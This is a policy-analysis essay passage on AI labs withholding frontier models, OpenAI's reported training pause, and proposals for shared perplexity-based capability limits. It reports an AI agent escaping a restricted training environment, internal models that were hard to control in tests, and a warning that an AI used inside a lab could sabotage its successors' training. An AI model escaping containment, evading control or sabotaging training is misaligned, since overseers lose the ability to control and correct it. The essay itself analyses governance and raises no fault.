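A developer that withholds a model from the public gets no deployment data from it. If that data were essential, developers would be very reluctant to withhold their best models.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that staff at both companies were debating in November 2026 whether to keep future models for internal use only, and that some wanted to stop training altogether. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to control in internal tests. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

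This suggests that many employees do not consider the data worth the risk of a release, though employees who worry about safety do not decide what their companies do. A developer that withholds a model also loses less data than it might seem, because people keep using the older models and the developer still collects their prompts. It loses only users' reactions to the new model's replies, which matter most for live training like Cursor's. Its staff can supply some of these reactions, but staff are few and unlike ordinary users.

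A withheld model can still help a company compete by writing code, running experiments and producing training data for a smaller model that the company does sell. Withholding the model also prevents rivals from distilling it. A decision not to release a model is therefore weak evidence that a company has chosen caution over speed. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and warns in its own policy that an AI system used widely inside a laboratory could sabotage the training of its successors.

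A pause in training is better evidence, because the developer gives up research time. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The company was evidently willing to slow down for a time without waiting for its rivals. ChatGPT remained available, so the pause itself cut off little user data.

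### Proposals for shared limits

If labs relax their safeguards because they fear their rivals, a limit that applies to all of them could remove that reason. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits on how capable their models become (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A lab would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

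The suggested measure is *perplexity*, which indicates how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives the correct next words in a text of *N* words the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_*N*, its perplexity is

e^(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his acknowledgement that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

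On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a broader version of the idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a lab would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and argued that shared rules would keep careful labs from being left behind.

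Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The education researcher Stephen Downes called it a fancy "way of saying there are no limits" (Downes 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*). That is too dismissive, since the proposal names a measure and comes with OpenAI's own figures. But it does not yet restrain anyone, because it has no numerical limit and no enforcer.

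Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining.

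Kaplan's last objection matters for user data because developers use people's ratings and choices mainly in the later stages of training, which a limit on perplexity would not restrict. If labs could no longer compete through better pretraining, this data and the users who supply it could become more valuable. The size of the increase would depend on whether labs trained on user reactions or on tasks that a computer can check. A shared limit could make labs safer in one respect while giving them more reason to avoid refusals that users dislike.

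Any shared limit would also require labs to know what their rivals are doing. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began reporting how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures. If other labs did the same, any of them would find it harder to hide a lead, and Anthropic could more easily tell whether its promises to match careful competitors applied.
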